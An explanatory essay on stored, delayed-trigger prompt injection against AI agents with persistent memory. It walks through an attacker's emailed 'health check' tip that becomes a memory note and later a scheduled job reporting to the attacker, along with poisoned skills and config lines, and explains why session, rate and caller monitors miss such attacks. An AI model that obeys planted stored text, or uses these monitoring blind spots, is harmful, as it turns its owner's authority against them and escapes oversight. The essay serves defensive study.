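# Monitoring AI agents when the adversary acted long before the harmful action

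## What a stored, delayed-trigger injection is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It can read and send email, open web pages, query a database or run shell commands. Many agents also keep notes between conversations, which an attacker can exploit in ways that aren't possible with a chatbot that has no memory. The attacker gets text into the notes, or into a file or support ticket that the agent will read later. Days or weeks afterward, the agent reads the text while working for someone else and acts on it.

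A stored injection is attacker-written text that enters an agent's storage and changes what the agent does later. It complicates monitoring agents for misuse because, when the harm happens, the person instructing the agent is innocent and the attacker may have been gone for weeks.

### Sessions, and what outlives them

A language model by itself retains nothing between calls. It receives text, called the context, and produces a continuation. For the next call, the software around the model has to supply the text again. A session is one run of an agent with its own conversation history, which the agent loses when the run ends. Persistent state is anything that outlasts the session and can appear in a later one, including memories, documents, files, database records, scheduled jobs, and skills, which are saved instructions for a particular kind of task.

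OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, is a convenient example because it stores its memory as a folder of text files. "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk", according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. One file for the user's preferences and another for long-term facts and decisions load at the start of a session. Notes from today and yesterday load when the user opens a new conversation. The agent has to search for older notes. The search can match meaning as well as exact words, so it may return a note that shares no phrase with the request. Fetching stored text and placing it in the context is called retrieval.

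Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the arrangement as a formula. At any step the context is

C = A(I, H, p, q)

where I stands for the developer's instructions, H for the history of the current session, q for the current input, and p for the part of the persistent state that the system has fetched at that step. A is the procedure that puts them together. The whole persistent state is a separate quantity, P, and the gap between P and p is where the delay in a stored injection comes from. Text can lie in P for months and do nothing, since the model never receives it. It starts to matter when it passes into p, either because the system loads that file every time or because a search, a file access or a tool call happens to bring it up.

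This can happen when no human is typing, because persistent agents also run in the background. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a paper on OpenClaw-style personal assistants, describes the model as processing a background run exactly like a conversation, with a system-generated prompt in place of the user's message. The caller (the user, account or process the agent is acting for at a given moment) may therefore be a timer.

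### Why stored text can act as an instruction

Everything in C reaches the model as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why that is a security problem. In a parameterised database query, the programmer fixes the command first and passes the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. Developers can mark some passages as data and train models to prioritise instructions from trusted sources. These measures help, but they don't give the model a strict separation between instructions and data, and David C thinks it very possible that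 nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

Prompt injection exploits that hole. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the system will process. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line of text in their CV instructing the model to approve them. The applicant can do this without an account on the recruiter's system.

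"Direct" and "indirect" describe how an injection reaches the agent. Xie and colleagues argue that, for agents with memory, how long the effect lasts is an independent question. Either kind of injection can end with the session or persist after it.

| | Effect ends with the session | Effect reaches a later session |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | A user talks the agent out of its rules for one conversation | A user gets the agent to save a false fact in a workspace that others share |
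| **Indirect** | Hidden text in a CV sways the model scoring it | An emailed tip becomes a memory note and shapes a task the owner requests days later |

Both entries in the right-hand column are stored injections. The term "memory poisoning", common in the research literature, can apply to more than one entry in the table because it specifies the store that the attacker corrupts but not how the attacker reaches it.

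Web developers dealt with delayed attacks long before agents existed. In second-order injection, a web application stores an attacker's input and later uses it unsafely in a query, page or command. Ollmann wrote in *Second-order Code Injection Attacks* that such an attack may not affect a victim for days or months, and that the application that accepts the input is often not the one that triggers the attack.

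In stored cross-site scripting (stored XSS), the attacker's input is a script. According to MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack patterns, the website saves the script as valid input and later sends it out in a page, and the visitor's browser runs it. PortSwigger's *Cross-site scripting (stored)* points out that the attacker doesn't need a separate way to reach each victim.

### The four stages

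Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot edit the agent's memory, rewrite its context or force it to retrieve anything. The attacker can only put text where the agent will encounter it during its normal work. The attack then has to pass through four stages.

The first stage is injection, in which the text enters through an interface open to outsiders, such as an inbox, a web page or a shared document. In the second, persistence, the text or something derived from it, such as a summary or a rule, goes into persistent state and survives the session. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes agents that go on applying an outside instruction as a rule or preference after the original content has disappeared. In the third, incorporation, normal loading or retrieval brings the stored material into the context of a later session. In the fourth, activation, the material changes an answer, a decision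 or a tool call in the direction the attacker wanted.

The attack can fail at any step. An agent may refuse to save the text. *Bad Memory* (2026), which covers two agent systems and four models, found that outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own trusted files, although hostile text already in those files did influence behaviour and continued to do so across sessions. A saved note may also never come up again, or it may come up and the model may still do the right thing. These obstacles are far from sufficient, however. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the end-to-end attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the attacker's intended effect occurred) averaged 41.9%.

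Planting is the moment the text goes into storage. The trigger is the later event that brings it into use, and the dwell time is the interval between the two. The attacker does not have to know what the trigger will be. It could be an innocent request from the owner, one of the agent's own routines, or an external event such as a timer going off.

### The confused deputy

The agent's permissions do not stop any of this because the agent is what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

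Tymshare's compiler (the program that translates source code into something a machine can run) had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and a user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write.

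An agent is usually in the compiler's position, because it holds its owner's permissions and the text that steers it comes from many sources. David C goes further and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", since people can only limit the damage it does, not repair it as they can a classical confused deputy.

### The health check

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes one case that shows all of this. Maloyan and Namiot invented the scenario, but they checked the steps that depend on the software against OpenClaw's source code as it stood in late April 2026.

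An attacker emails an agent's owner a friendly tip about running a daily "health check" and includes a web address that the attacker controls. The agent processes the inbox and summarises the email, including the address, in a memory note. Some days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that will send its reports to the address in the note.

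OpenClaw reserves the scheduling tool for the owner, so the attacker could not have created this job by writing to the agent directly. The restriction works as designed but does not stop the attack, because the owner did ask for a job and the software treats the call as the owner's. The owner can see which tool the agent is calling, but cannot tell from this that the address inside the call came from a stranger. This is another confused deputy problem, but the attacker is harder to identify. Checking the current user would have identified the culprit at Tymshare, where the person running the compiler supplied the damaging file name, but here it would identify the victim.

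The attack can continue after activation because a scheduled job is itself persistent state. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a scheduler that stores jobs, wakes the agent at the set time and can send the output to a web address. The health check can therefore keep reporting to the attacker without further instructions from anyone.

A log of these events would contain only metadata, going by OpenClaw's *Audit history*, which documents a somewhat later version than the one Maloyan and Namiot examined. The log records which runs started and finished, which tools the agent used and how each use turned out. It never includes message bodies, tool arguments, tool results or web addresses, and records of messages are off unless the owner turns them on. For the health check, the log would contain roughly the following.

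| Stage | What happens | Who is present | What the audit log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | The email arrives | The attacker, as sender | The agent's run; the message's arrival only if the owner has turned on message records |
| Persistence | The agent writes the note | Nobody besides the agent | A tool action, if the agent used a tool to save the note, without the note's text |
| Incorporation | The owner asks for the health check and the agent retrieves the note | The owner | A new run and a memory lookup, without what the lookup returned |
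| Activation | The agent creates the job | The owner | A scheduling action and its outcome, without the address |
| Later runs | The job reports to the attacker's address | Nobody | The start and end of each run |

The attacker and the job's creation appear in separate rows of the audit log, days apart, and nothing in the log connects them. If the owner doesn't get to the health check for five weeks, the earlier rows will also be unavailable, because queries only return records from the last 30 days. OpenClaw's separately stored session transcripts also provide evidence, as does the job's definition, which has to contain the address.

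### Watching the caller and watching the content

Caller-centric monitoring bases detection on who is asking, how often, and what has happened in the current session. When the agent creates the health-check job, the caller it checks is a legitimate owner who has made a single, reasonable request. Content-centric monitoring bases detection on the stored text, where it came from, and how it influences an action, regardless of who is asking. It relies on provenance, a record of where stored content came from and what it was derived from.

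In web security, the point where untrusted data enters a system is called a source, and the operation where it can do harm is called a sink. In the example, the inbox is the source and the scheduler is the sink. Taint tracking marks untrusted data at the source and copies the mark to everything derived from it, so the mark is still present at the sink.

A monitor can check content at three points: when the agent writes it to storage, when the agent reads it back, and just before an action that depends on it runs. Xie and colleagues divide the governance of persistent state the same way, into what may persist, what may re-enter the context and how much influence it may have. The defence proposed by Maloyan and Namiot also operates at memory writes, at memory retrieval and just before consequential actions. It refuses actions with untrusted origins unless the owner has approved that exact action.

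A check run when the injection is stored has access to the email and can identify its sender. But nothing bad has happened yet, and many honest people send tips with links, so a filter strict enough to block this email would also block many of theirs.

When the agent reads the note back, the owner's request is also available, so a checker has more information. But the note is now in the agent's own words, and without provenance it looks like any other note. OpenClaw has moved toward tracking provenance since April. According to the November 2026 version of its *Memory provenance and deletion*, the software marks its two main memory files as untrusted if the agent writes to them after reading material from the network, and then stops loading them automatically. The health check may therefore not run today exactly as Maloyan and Namiot traced it. The same document lists remaining gaps, including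 direct edits that may not record which session an entry came from and paraphrases that the software does not track.

The check before the action is the last chance to prevent harm, and it examines the most concrete evidence, a job about to send reports to a particular address. An action gate is a check of this kind that sits outside the model and can block a consequential tool call even if an attacker has persuaded the model to make it. But to distinguish an address the owner chose from one a stranger supplied, the gate needs a record of the address's source that was made when the email arrived days earlier and that survived the agent's summary.

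## The structural argument: what session, rate and caller monitors can see

Online services already watch for abuse by comparing each visit with normal visits, counting requests, and recording how each account has behaved. These methods work against someone who is guessing passwords or copying a whole website, because that person has to be connected and doing something unusual while the monitor is running. In a stored injection, the attacker plants the instructions without causing any immediate harm, and is gone by the time they trigger the harmful action.

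Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, concludes that the full attack is never visible to traditional detection at any single moment. That is true of the health check, but these monitors may still be useful against some stored injections, depending largely on what they measure and how often the attacker has to act.

### Anomaly detection over one session

A session monitor compares one run of an agent with what a normal run looks like. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds a profile of normal behaviour from logged sequences of tool calls, then checks whether each new sequence fits. The profile has to allow for harmless variation. In the paper's medical example, an agent guiding a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. *TrajAD* (2026) instead trains a model to check an agent's steps, and halts the run before the next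 step if the model finds an anomaly, such as an invented tool parameter or an endless loop.

This approach can detect an attack only if the attack makes the session look abnormal. In the health check, the harmful session consists of a request from the owner, a memory lookup and a call to the scheduler, which is the same sequence an honest health check would produce. The session in which the email arrived is just as ordinary, because the agent read the inbox and saved a note, as it presumably does every day. Only the connection between the sessions is abnormal, because an address that a stranger supplied in the earlier session became a destination in the later one. A monitor that starts afresh with each session has no record of that connection.

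### Rate limiting

A rate limit caps how often a caller may do something. The usual mechanism is a token bucket, which the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* specifies with two numbers, a fill rate r and a capacity Bmax. After a wait of Δt seconds, the number of tokens B in the bucket becomes

B ← min(Bmax, B + rΔt)

A request of size S may go ahead if B ≥ S, and the system then subtracts S from B. The caller can empty a full bucket in a quick burst of requests, but cannot spend more than Bmax + rT tokens over any period of T seconds.

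Large providers use this rule. Anthropic applies it to each customer organisation's use of its Claude models, according to its *Rate limits*. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, counts one token per request and applies the limit across all the APIs that an account runs in a region, according to *Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway*.

Suppose a token bucket limits writes to an agent's memory. It holds ten tokens and gains one a minute, and each write uses one. The attacker's email leads the agent to save one note, and a minute later the bucket is full again. Days later the owner creates one job, which then sends reports on schedule. None of this reaches the limit. A stricter limit wouldn't help, because to block the attacker's single write the bucket would have to hold less than one token, and then nobody could save anything.

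The rate limit also applies to the wrong party. The attacker's email reaches the model through the owner's agent, so processing it uses up the owner's allowance, and the system has no separate allowance for the attacker.

### Scoring the caller

Caller scoring uses the caller's identity and record to estimate how far to trust a request. The inputs might include the account's age, its past violations, and its usual device and working hours. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes a very simple relative of this, in which Anthropic automatically raises an organisation's limits once its usage passes certain thresholds. This gives organisations with a longer history more latitude, though it isn't a security score.

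Agents also use cruder versions that base trust on the channel. In the version of OpenClaw that Maloyan and Namiot examined, paired direct-message contacts can get a session with access to the host computer, while group chats run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fewer powers. OpenClaw's threat model treats every channel except the owner's paired messages as untrusted.

All of this assumes that the caller is responsible for what the request does. In the health check, the caller at the trigger is the owner, using their own account to ask for something they really want. The owner is trustworthy, so the score should be excellent, and making it more accurate would only clear the session with more confidence.

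### Why a better detector of this kind does not help

The problem has a simple general form. Let X be everything a monitor records about the caller, and let A be 1 for an attacked session and 0 for a normal one. A detector is a rule d that assigns each possible value of X a probability of raising an alarm. Its true positive rate (the share of attacked sessions it flags) and false positive rate (the share of normal sessions it flags) are the averages

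TPR = E[d(X) | A = 1]

FPR = E[d(X) | A = 0]

If X has the same distribution in attacked and normal sessions, d(X) has the same average in both, so TPR = FPR. This holds for every rule d, however sophisticated it is or however much data it was built on. Changing the alarm threshold changes both rates by the same amount.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are attacked, and a detector flags 5% of sessions whether or not they are attacked. It raises about 500 alarms, which include an average of 0.5 attacked sessions, the same as if 500 sessions were picked at random.

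If the two distributions differ slightly, the detector can do only slightly better than chance. The gap between its TPR and FPR cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of callers.

The premise won't always hold exactly. If an attacker plants text in the finance team's shared folder, finance staff will appear more often in attacked sessions, so job title will help somewhat to predict which sessions are attacked. But it only identifies the people exposed to the text. It is more useful to compare attacked sessions with normal sessions in which the same people make the same requests, and the caller's features don't distinguish the two.

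The derivation also holds when X describes something other than a caller, such as the names and order of the tools an agent used, as long as honest work produces the same patterns as an attack.

### A detector that flagged honest work

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector of almost exactly this type. In the attack, a retrieved document causes the agent to save a malicious rule in memory. In a later session, the agent looks up the rule and emails information to an outsider. The detector used only the names, order and number of tool calls in that later session, not the contents of the memory or the recipient of the email.

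Leong trained it on 2,520 attacked runs across nine models, and it was very good at separating successful attacks from failed ones. The distinguishing pattern was a memory lookup before an email. This makes sense because an agent that can get the attacker's address only by looking it up has to do that before sending the email.

But honest agents also look things up before they send email. Leong ran 4,160 harmless sessions on 13 models. In each session, the agent had to write a status email and might have meeting times, deadlines or contact details in memory. The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions where lookups were optional and 57.6% of those where they were mandatory. With 200 more harmless sessions from a fourteenth model included, it flagged all 1,713 sessions in which a lookup came before an email and none of the other 2,647. The false positive rate was between 76% and 100% for models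 that almost always check their memory before acting, which is usually a good habit.

The detector caught 98% of successful attacks. But if 1 session in 100 is an attack, it raises about 25 false alarms for each attack caught, even at its lowest false positive rate of 24.7%. Leong recommended the pattern as a first-stage filter in an earlier version of the paper but later withdrew the recommendation.

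The pattern also appeared when attacks failed. In 20 runs each, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always looked up memory before emailing and never sent anything to the attacker. The detector responded to memory use, which is necessary for the attack but is not itself a sign of one.

### Fifteen thousand candidates

Perhaps monitoring could start from the harm and work backwards. Companies often collect their logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which searches for related events. Events are easy to relate if they share an account or happen close together, but the attacker's email and the owner's scheduled job involve different accounts and happen far apart in time.

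Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an organisation's agents store 500 external items a day, including emails, tickets and web pages, and that a harmful action follows 30 days after planting. The number of items that could be responsible is

500 × 30 = 15,000

Reading all 15,000 items at two minutes each would take 500 hours. The investigator also doesn't know the dwell time in advance, and each further day adds 500 items. If the action depended on a combination of two planted items, there would be about 112 million pairs to consider.

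Now suppose the system kept a log of what it loaded into the agent's context, and the log lists eight stored items for the session. Reading them takes 16 minutes, and they form only 28 pairs. The organisation stored as much as before, but the investigator can ignore everything the model never received.

A log of the agent's tool calls may miss stored text, because the surrounding software can load it without a tool call. Leong delivered text this way in 40 attacks on each of two models. GPT-4.1 carried out the attack 33 times and GPT-4o 20 times, and the log contained no memory lookup that could have revealed the source. Leong points out that standard conventions for recording agent activity already let operators record retrieval as a separate type of event, so they can close this gap.

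The figure of eight may also be optimistic for long sessions. Maloyan and Namiot's defence keeps a set of everything that has appeared in the context since the session began, including earlier tool results, skills and retrieved notes, and that set can grow large. An item's presence in the set also doesn't prove that it influenced the action, which is why some researchers have proposed causal audits of memory.

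### The agent as author

The log of loaded items may lead only to a note that the agent wrote. Once the agent had summarised the health-check email, the storage system could record that the agent had created the note while running under the owner's identity. Anyone who later checks the note's author will find an accurate record, but won't learn from it where the address came from.

Schneider writes that if an agent stores summaries of email for weeks without recording their provenance and later misbehaves, it may be impossible to work out which email was responsible. Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents* provides some experimental support, reporting preliminary tests on agents doing financial tasks. In many cases the researchers could not reliably trace the source of the injection, although the post gives no figures.

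The summary in the health check drops the fact that the information came from a stranger. Summaries can also drop the fact that information is confidential. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a secret setting that enters a system, is rewritten as neutral prose in a weekly digest, and then leaves as an attachment to a status update.

### Actions with no caller

When a timer sets off a stored attack, there may be no caller to score, but the system still has to enter something in the caller field. If it enters the owner who created the job, the monitor scores the victim. If it enters the scheduler's own account, the value is the same for every job, so the monitor can't use it to tell malicious jobs from legitimate ones.

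Sometimes no agent is involved when the harmful action happens. In another of Maloyan and Namiot's scenarios, the owner asks an agent to follow an online guide to configuring the command line, and a harmful line from the guide ends up in a file that runs whenever the owner opens a terminal. The line runs later as part of the owner's terminal session, so a monitor of agent sessions has nothing to examine.

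### Catching the attacker at planting

The attacker must be present at planting, and caller scoring can help if the attacker is a caller at that point. Maloyan and Namiot give a hypothetical example in which a member of a group chat asks someone's agent to install a skill that delivers the morning news. The skill works, but three weeks later, when the owner asks for a tax summary, the agent also forwards fifty of the owner's messages to an unknown address. A rule that only trusted contacts may install skills would have stopped this, however long the dwell time, because the attacker made the request. The same applies to a shared workspace where one user plants text for the others.

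Email is harder because when an agent processes an inbox, the caller is the owner or a timer, and the sender is just part of the data. A system can still look up the sender's reputation, and Schneider recommends giving content a trust score based partly on its source before it can influence memory. But that score is attached to the text, so this is already a step toward content-centric monitoring, and the score helps at the trigger only if the system stores it with the note. A stranger with a clean record, or an attacker using a trusted contact's hijacked account, may also score well enough to get through.

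A monitor could also ignore the caller and scan each session's text for injections. Xie and colleagues tried this with four open-source guardrails, models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They planted text in one session, discarded the conversation, and started a new session with an innocent request. They then measured how often each guardrail detected the attack.

| Guardrail | Detected in the planting session | Detected in the activation session |
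|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The figures for the activation session include only cases where the agent had saved the text and the system had reloaded it. The equal-distribution result doesn't explain these failures, because the guardrails read the text, which differs between attacked and normal sessions. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures to a design that treats each interaction as self-contained. A better classifier might well catch more of these attacks, but improving the caller score would not help.

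### Attacks that need many writes

Some stored attacks take more than one write. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,227 test cases, separates attacks that rely on a single dormant record from attacks that spread their content over several records. In the second kind, each record looks plausible alone, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves them together. Splitting the content helps an attacker get past a filter that checks one record at a time, but it also gives a monitor more events to connect.

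A rate limit still may not help. Gao and colleagues illustrate the split attack with three records, each stored in a separate interaction, and no workable limit would block three writes. Volume becomes a useful signal when an attack needs hundreds or thousands of writes, as in second-order denial of service, where an attacker fills a database with junk before exploiting it.

Short of that, a monitor can look for similarities between sessions. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who sends related injections to agents run by different teams in one organisation. All the traffic passes through a shared gateway, which records prompts, tool calls and timing. Their method scores each pair of sessions for similarity. A pair from the same attacker scored higher than an unrelated pair about 82% of the time (an AUROC of 0.82, where chance is 0.5),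 while scores from detectors designed for single sessions stayed near chance.

The useful signals were the structure of the tool use and the style of the writing. Timing added nothing on this benchmark, even for repeated attacks, so it received a weight of zero in the final score. The method needs repetition, because each group of sessions must have at least three members and a lone planted email would count as noise. The test excludes cases in which the organisation's own systems carry the attacker's text from one agent's session to another's, as shared memory can.

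Azarafrooz tested a more direct approach, in which a language model reads many sessions and decides whether they add up to an attack. The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones, half of them designed to look suspicious. In the original version, every attack includes something that a monitor could catch in a single session. In the second version, many of those sessions are reworded to look like authorised work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the material in three ways.

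| What the model read | Attacks caught, original version | Attacks caught, reworded version | False alarms on 14 suspicious-looking harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The whole log at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

Reading the whole log did no better than reading one session at a time. In the reworded version, it caught five attacks that the session-by-session reading missed, but missed six that the other method caught. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages go unnoticed among many ordinary ones. The logs fitted easily into the model's context, so the early sessions were not cut off.

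Selecting entries worked best, but with 26 attacks, each scenario accounts for almost four percentage points, and all the results come from one family of models. Selection may also work better on these attacks than it would on the health check, because the selector favours messages it scores as surprising and might never pick a friendly tip about a health check.

### Reading the arguments of an action

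A session monitor can detect attacks better if it reads the content of the agent's tool calls and the responses. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared detectors with and without this content, using agents that call tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. With only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, the AUROC for distinguishing attacked sessions from normal ones was about 0.64. Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised the AUROC above 0.89, and the best model reached 0.975.

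These figures come from tests on tasks that were absent from the training data. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both the training and test data, the metadata detector's score rose to 0.898, apparently because it had learned to recognise the tasks. A similar effect could explain much of the published success of session monitors. The attacks in Zavrak's main dataset also tampered directly with a tool's inputs or outputs, so the results show that content is informative but not that the detector would catch a stored injection.

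In the health check, the revealing argument is the web address in the scheduled job, which a monitor could flag as a destination the owner has never used. Zavrak's detector also links two tool calls when text from the first call's response reappears in the second call's arguments, so it could connect the address in the job to the note. But it only matches text from the beginning of a response, so it might miss an address further down.

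An unfamiliar recipient is a weaker sign of an attack when the agent often has honest reasons to contact new people. In Leong's first set of harmless sessions, the agents emailed only colleagues, and a rule that flagged outside recipients separated attacks from honest work perfectly. Leong then ran 200 sessions in which the job was to email a client, supplier or auditor. The agents completed 129 of these emails, and the rule flagged every one because all the recipients were outsiders. A narrower rule, which also required a memory lookup before the email, still flagged 58 of them, or 45%. The outside-recipient rule could therefore be used safely on an agent that writes only to a fixed list of colleagues, but not on a sales assistant.

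The defences in the Fraunhofer tests often detected a dormant injection only after the agent had taken the risky action, and Zavrak's detector classifies a session only once it is over. That is too late to stop an email that has already gone out, but an alarm about the health check could still be useful, because the owner could delete the job before the first scheduled report.

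## The record of second-order injection in web applications

Web security researchers have been writing since at least 2002 about attacks that are stored before they take effect. Chris Anley described one that year in *Advanced SQL Injection in SQL Server Applications*. SQL is the language applications use to send commands to a database. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database interprets it as part of a command. Developers often defended against this by escaping the input, which means marking special characters so the database treats them as ordinary text.

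In Anley's example, an attacker registers on a website with a username that contains special characters. The website escapes the name correctly, so the database stores exactly what the attacker typed. Later, the attacker asks to change their password. The website fetches the username from the database and puts it into a new command without escaping it. The special characters change what the command means, and the website resets the administrator's password instead of the attacker's.

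The registration form handled the name properly, so a test of that form would find nothing wrong. The flaw is in the password page, which treats the name as safe because it came from the database. The attacker also requests the password change, so a monitor that watches callers would still be watching the right person. In most of the attacks that researchers described next, the caller is not the attacker.

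### Four places where stored input turns up

In the mid-2000s, Ollmann extended the idea beyond SQL in the TechnicalInfo whitepaper *Second-order Code Injection*. It sorts the attacks into four classes by the application that eventually uses the stored text.

| Class | Example of where the text reappears | Usual victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Popularity features in the same application | A list of the most popular searches | Other visitors |
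| 2. Popularity statistics in another application | A report compiled from the web server's logs | Administrators |
| 3. Internal support applications | A customer record on a help-desk screen | Staff |
| 4. Features that combine several saved inputs in one command | A search for the nearest shop, using a saved address | The database |

In the second class, a well-defended website can still pass on an attack. Web servers log what each visitor's browser reports about itself, and a visitor can change that report to anything. Many statistics tools cleaned the web addresses in the logs but showed the browser's report to an administrator without cleaning it. The public website might never display the report.

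In the third class, developers may see little reason to check a customer's personal details, because no other customer can view them. Help desk staff can, however, and Ollmann points out that an attacker can speed up the attack by phoning the support line and asking someone to correct an address. The employee who opens the record is in much the same position as the owner who asks for the health check, since both are doing something reasonable with text they have no reason to suspect.

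### Waiting for an answer

Testers usually check a website for injection by submitting a harmless string and looking for it in the reply. If the website stores the string and another application uses it a week later, the reply contains no evidence of a flaw.

Ollmann's solution was to give every test string a unique identifier, linked to a record of when and where the tester submitted it, and for which test. The tester then revisits the website's pages at different times to look for the strings. Some tests might need 100 to 10,000 submissions, because a search term has to become popular before it appears in a list of popular searches.

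Testers can't revisit pages they have no access to, such as a help-desk screen. For those cases, they include in the test string a web address on a server they control. If an internal application ever runs the string, it contacts the server, and the tester can use the identifier in the request to trace it to a particular submission. Ollmann recommended leaving the server listening for anywhere from hours to weeks, and beyond the end of the test.

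When testers label the text they plant, the evidence of harm includes a reference to its source, so an investigator doesn't have to search thousands of stored items. Real attackers don't label their submissions, so an operator who wants the same link has to record each submission's source when it arrives.

Commercial scanners were still bad at finding stored flaws several years later. In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) tested eleven black-box scanners, which examine a website as a visitor would, without access to its code. The researchers built a photo-sharing site with sixteen known vulnerabilities and ran each scanner on it in three modes. In the first, the scanner received only the site's address. In the second, it also received a login. In the third, a person first browsed the vulnerable pages while the scanner monitored the session.

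| Flaw | Scanners that found it from the address alone | Scanners that found it in any mode |
|---|---|---|
| Script returned immediately by the search page | 10 | 11 |
| SQL injection in the login form | 6 | 11 |
| Stored script in a public guestbook | 5 | 10 |
| Stored script in a photo comment, after login and a preview | 0 | 0 |
| Stored SQL injection through a user's first name | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the scanners found the guestbook flaw, so storage alone didn't prevent detection. A guestbook displays what people write in it, so a scanner only has to look at the page again. To find the photo comment flaw, a scanner had to log in, write a comment and confirm a preview. To find the SQL flaw, it had to create an account, because the website asked for a first name at registration and later used it on a page of people with similar names. A group of students with average security skills found both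 of these flaws, so neither was especially obscure.

In *Database Traffic Interception for Graybox Detection of Stored and Context-Sensitive XSS*, Steinhauser and Tůma (2020) cite other comparisons with similar results. In one by Bau and colleagues, eight scanners were fairly good at finding scripts that a website returns immediately but considerably worse at finding stored ones.

### Starting from the database

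Steinhauser and Tůma's scanner avoids the wait by changing what the website receives from the database, rather than trying to get a test string into the database through the website.

The scanner first requests a page normally, while a modified database reports every piece of text the website fetches to build it. The scanner then requests the page again, and the database replaces one of those pieces with a test string containing characters that could let an attacker's text run as code. The scanner finds the string in the finished page and checks whether the website has made those characters harmless for the place where they appear.

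The researchers ran this method, along with tests of ordinary inputs, on eight established open-source applications and found 71 flaws that they could exploit through the normal user interface. Three existing scanners found 15, 18 and 34. The researchers classified 44 of the 71 as stored flaws. Four of the applications had only stored flaws, ten in total, and the existing scanners found none of them.

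The method skips the planting stage, so it can flag text that attackers can't change. In 15 further cases, the researchers could run a script only by writing directly to the database. They still recommend treating all text from the database as unsafe. Developers who write the code that saves a value usually can't anticipate every later use of it, and a new feature may let users edit something that was once fixed.

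Replacing one value at a time was the most thorough approach, but it took three to seven times as long as a standard scan. When the scanner replaced every value on a page at once, it found only 40 of the 71 flaws. Replacing many values together is more likely to crash the application and can prevent some of the code from running.

### Joining two data flows

Researchers can look for stored flaws in an application's source code without running the application. Ordinary taint tracking loses track of untrusted input when it goes into a database. The code that saves a comment and the code that displays it may be in separate files that don't refer to each other.

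*Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Dahse and Holz, 2014) introduced the first automated code analysis to detect second-order vulnerabilities. It treats the attack as two data flows, one from a source into a store and another from the store to a sink. Because the analysis may reach the second flow first, it may find code that prints a database column to a web page before it can determine whether an attacker could have written to that column.

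The analysis therefore records each possible flaw that depends on the column and postpones the decision until it has gone through the rest of the application and collected every write. It then reports the cases where untrusted text can reach the column and then the sink without suitable treatment. The same approach works for other stores, such as session data.

*TaintRadar* (Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete, 2026) gives the example of a comment form in which one script saves three values and a second script displays them. The first script converts the user's number to an integer and encodes the title so that a browser can't interpret it as code, but it saves the comment unchanged.

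| Value | Treatment before saving | Can it carry a script to the display page? | Can it alter an SQL command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User number | Converted to an integer | No | No |
| Title | Encoded for web pages | No | Yes |
| Comment | None | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the analysis reads the display script first. It finds that three columns, the number, the title and the comment, go to a web page, and it leaves all three undecided. When it reaches the script that saves the comment, it can clear the number and the title but has to report the comment. It could clear the comment too if only the developers' text were ever written to that column.

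Whether stored text is dangerous depends on where it will be used as well as where it came from, so a single label of "safe" or "unsafe" isn't enough. The title is safe to display, but if a third script later inserted it into an SQL command, an attacker could use it to change the command.

Dahse and Holz found 159 second-order flaws in six popular applications. About 21% of the reports from their analysis were false, which implies roughly 40 false alarms, a manageable number for a developer who has to review each report once. The analysis identified about 70% of the database columns that an attacker could write to, so it would have missed any flaws that depended on the other 30%.

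Persistent cross-site scripting accounted for 97% of the valid reports, leaving about five flaws of other kinds. Anley's attack on the password page illustrates the problem well, but most of the second-order flaws in these applications would have harmed a visitor's browser instead.

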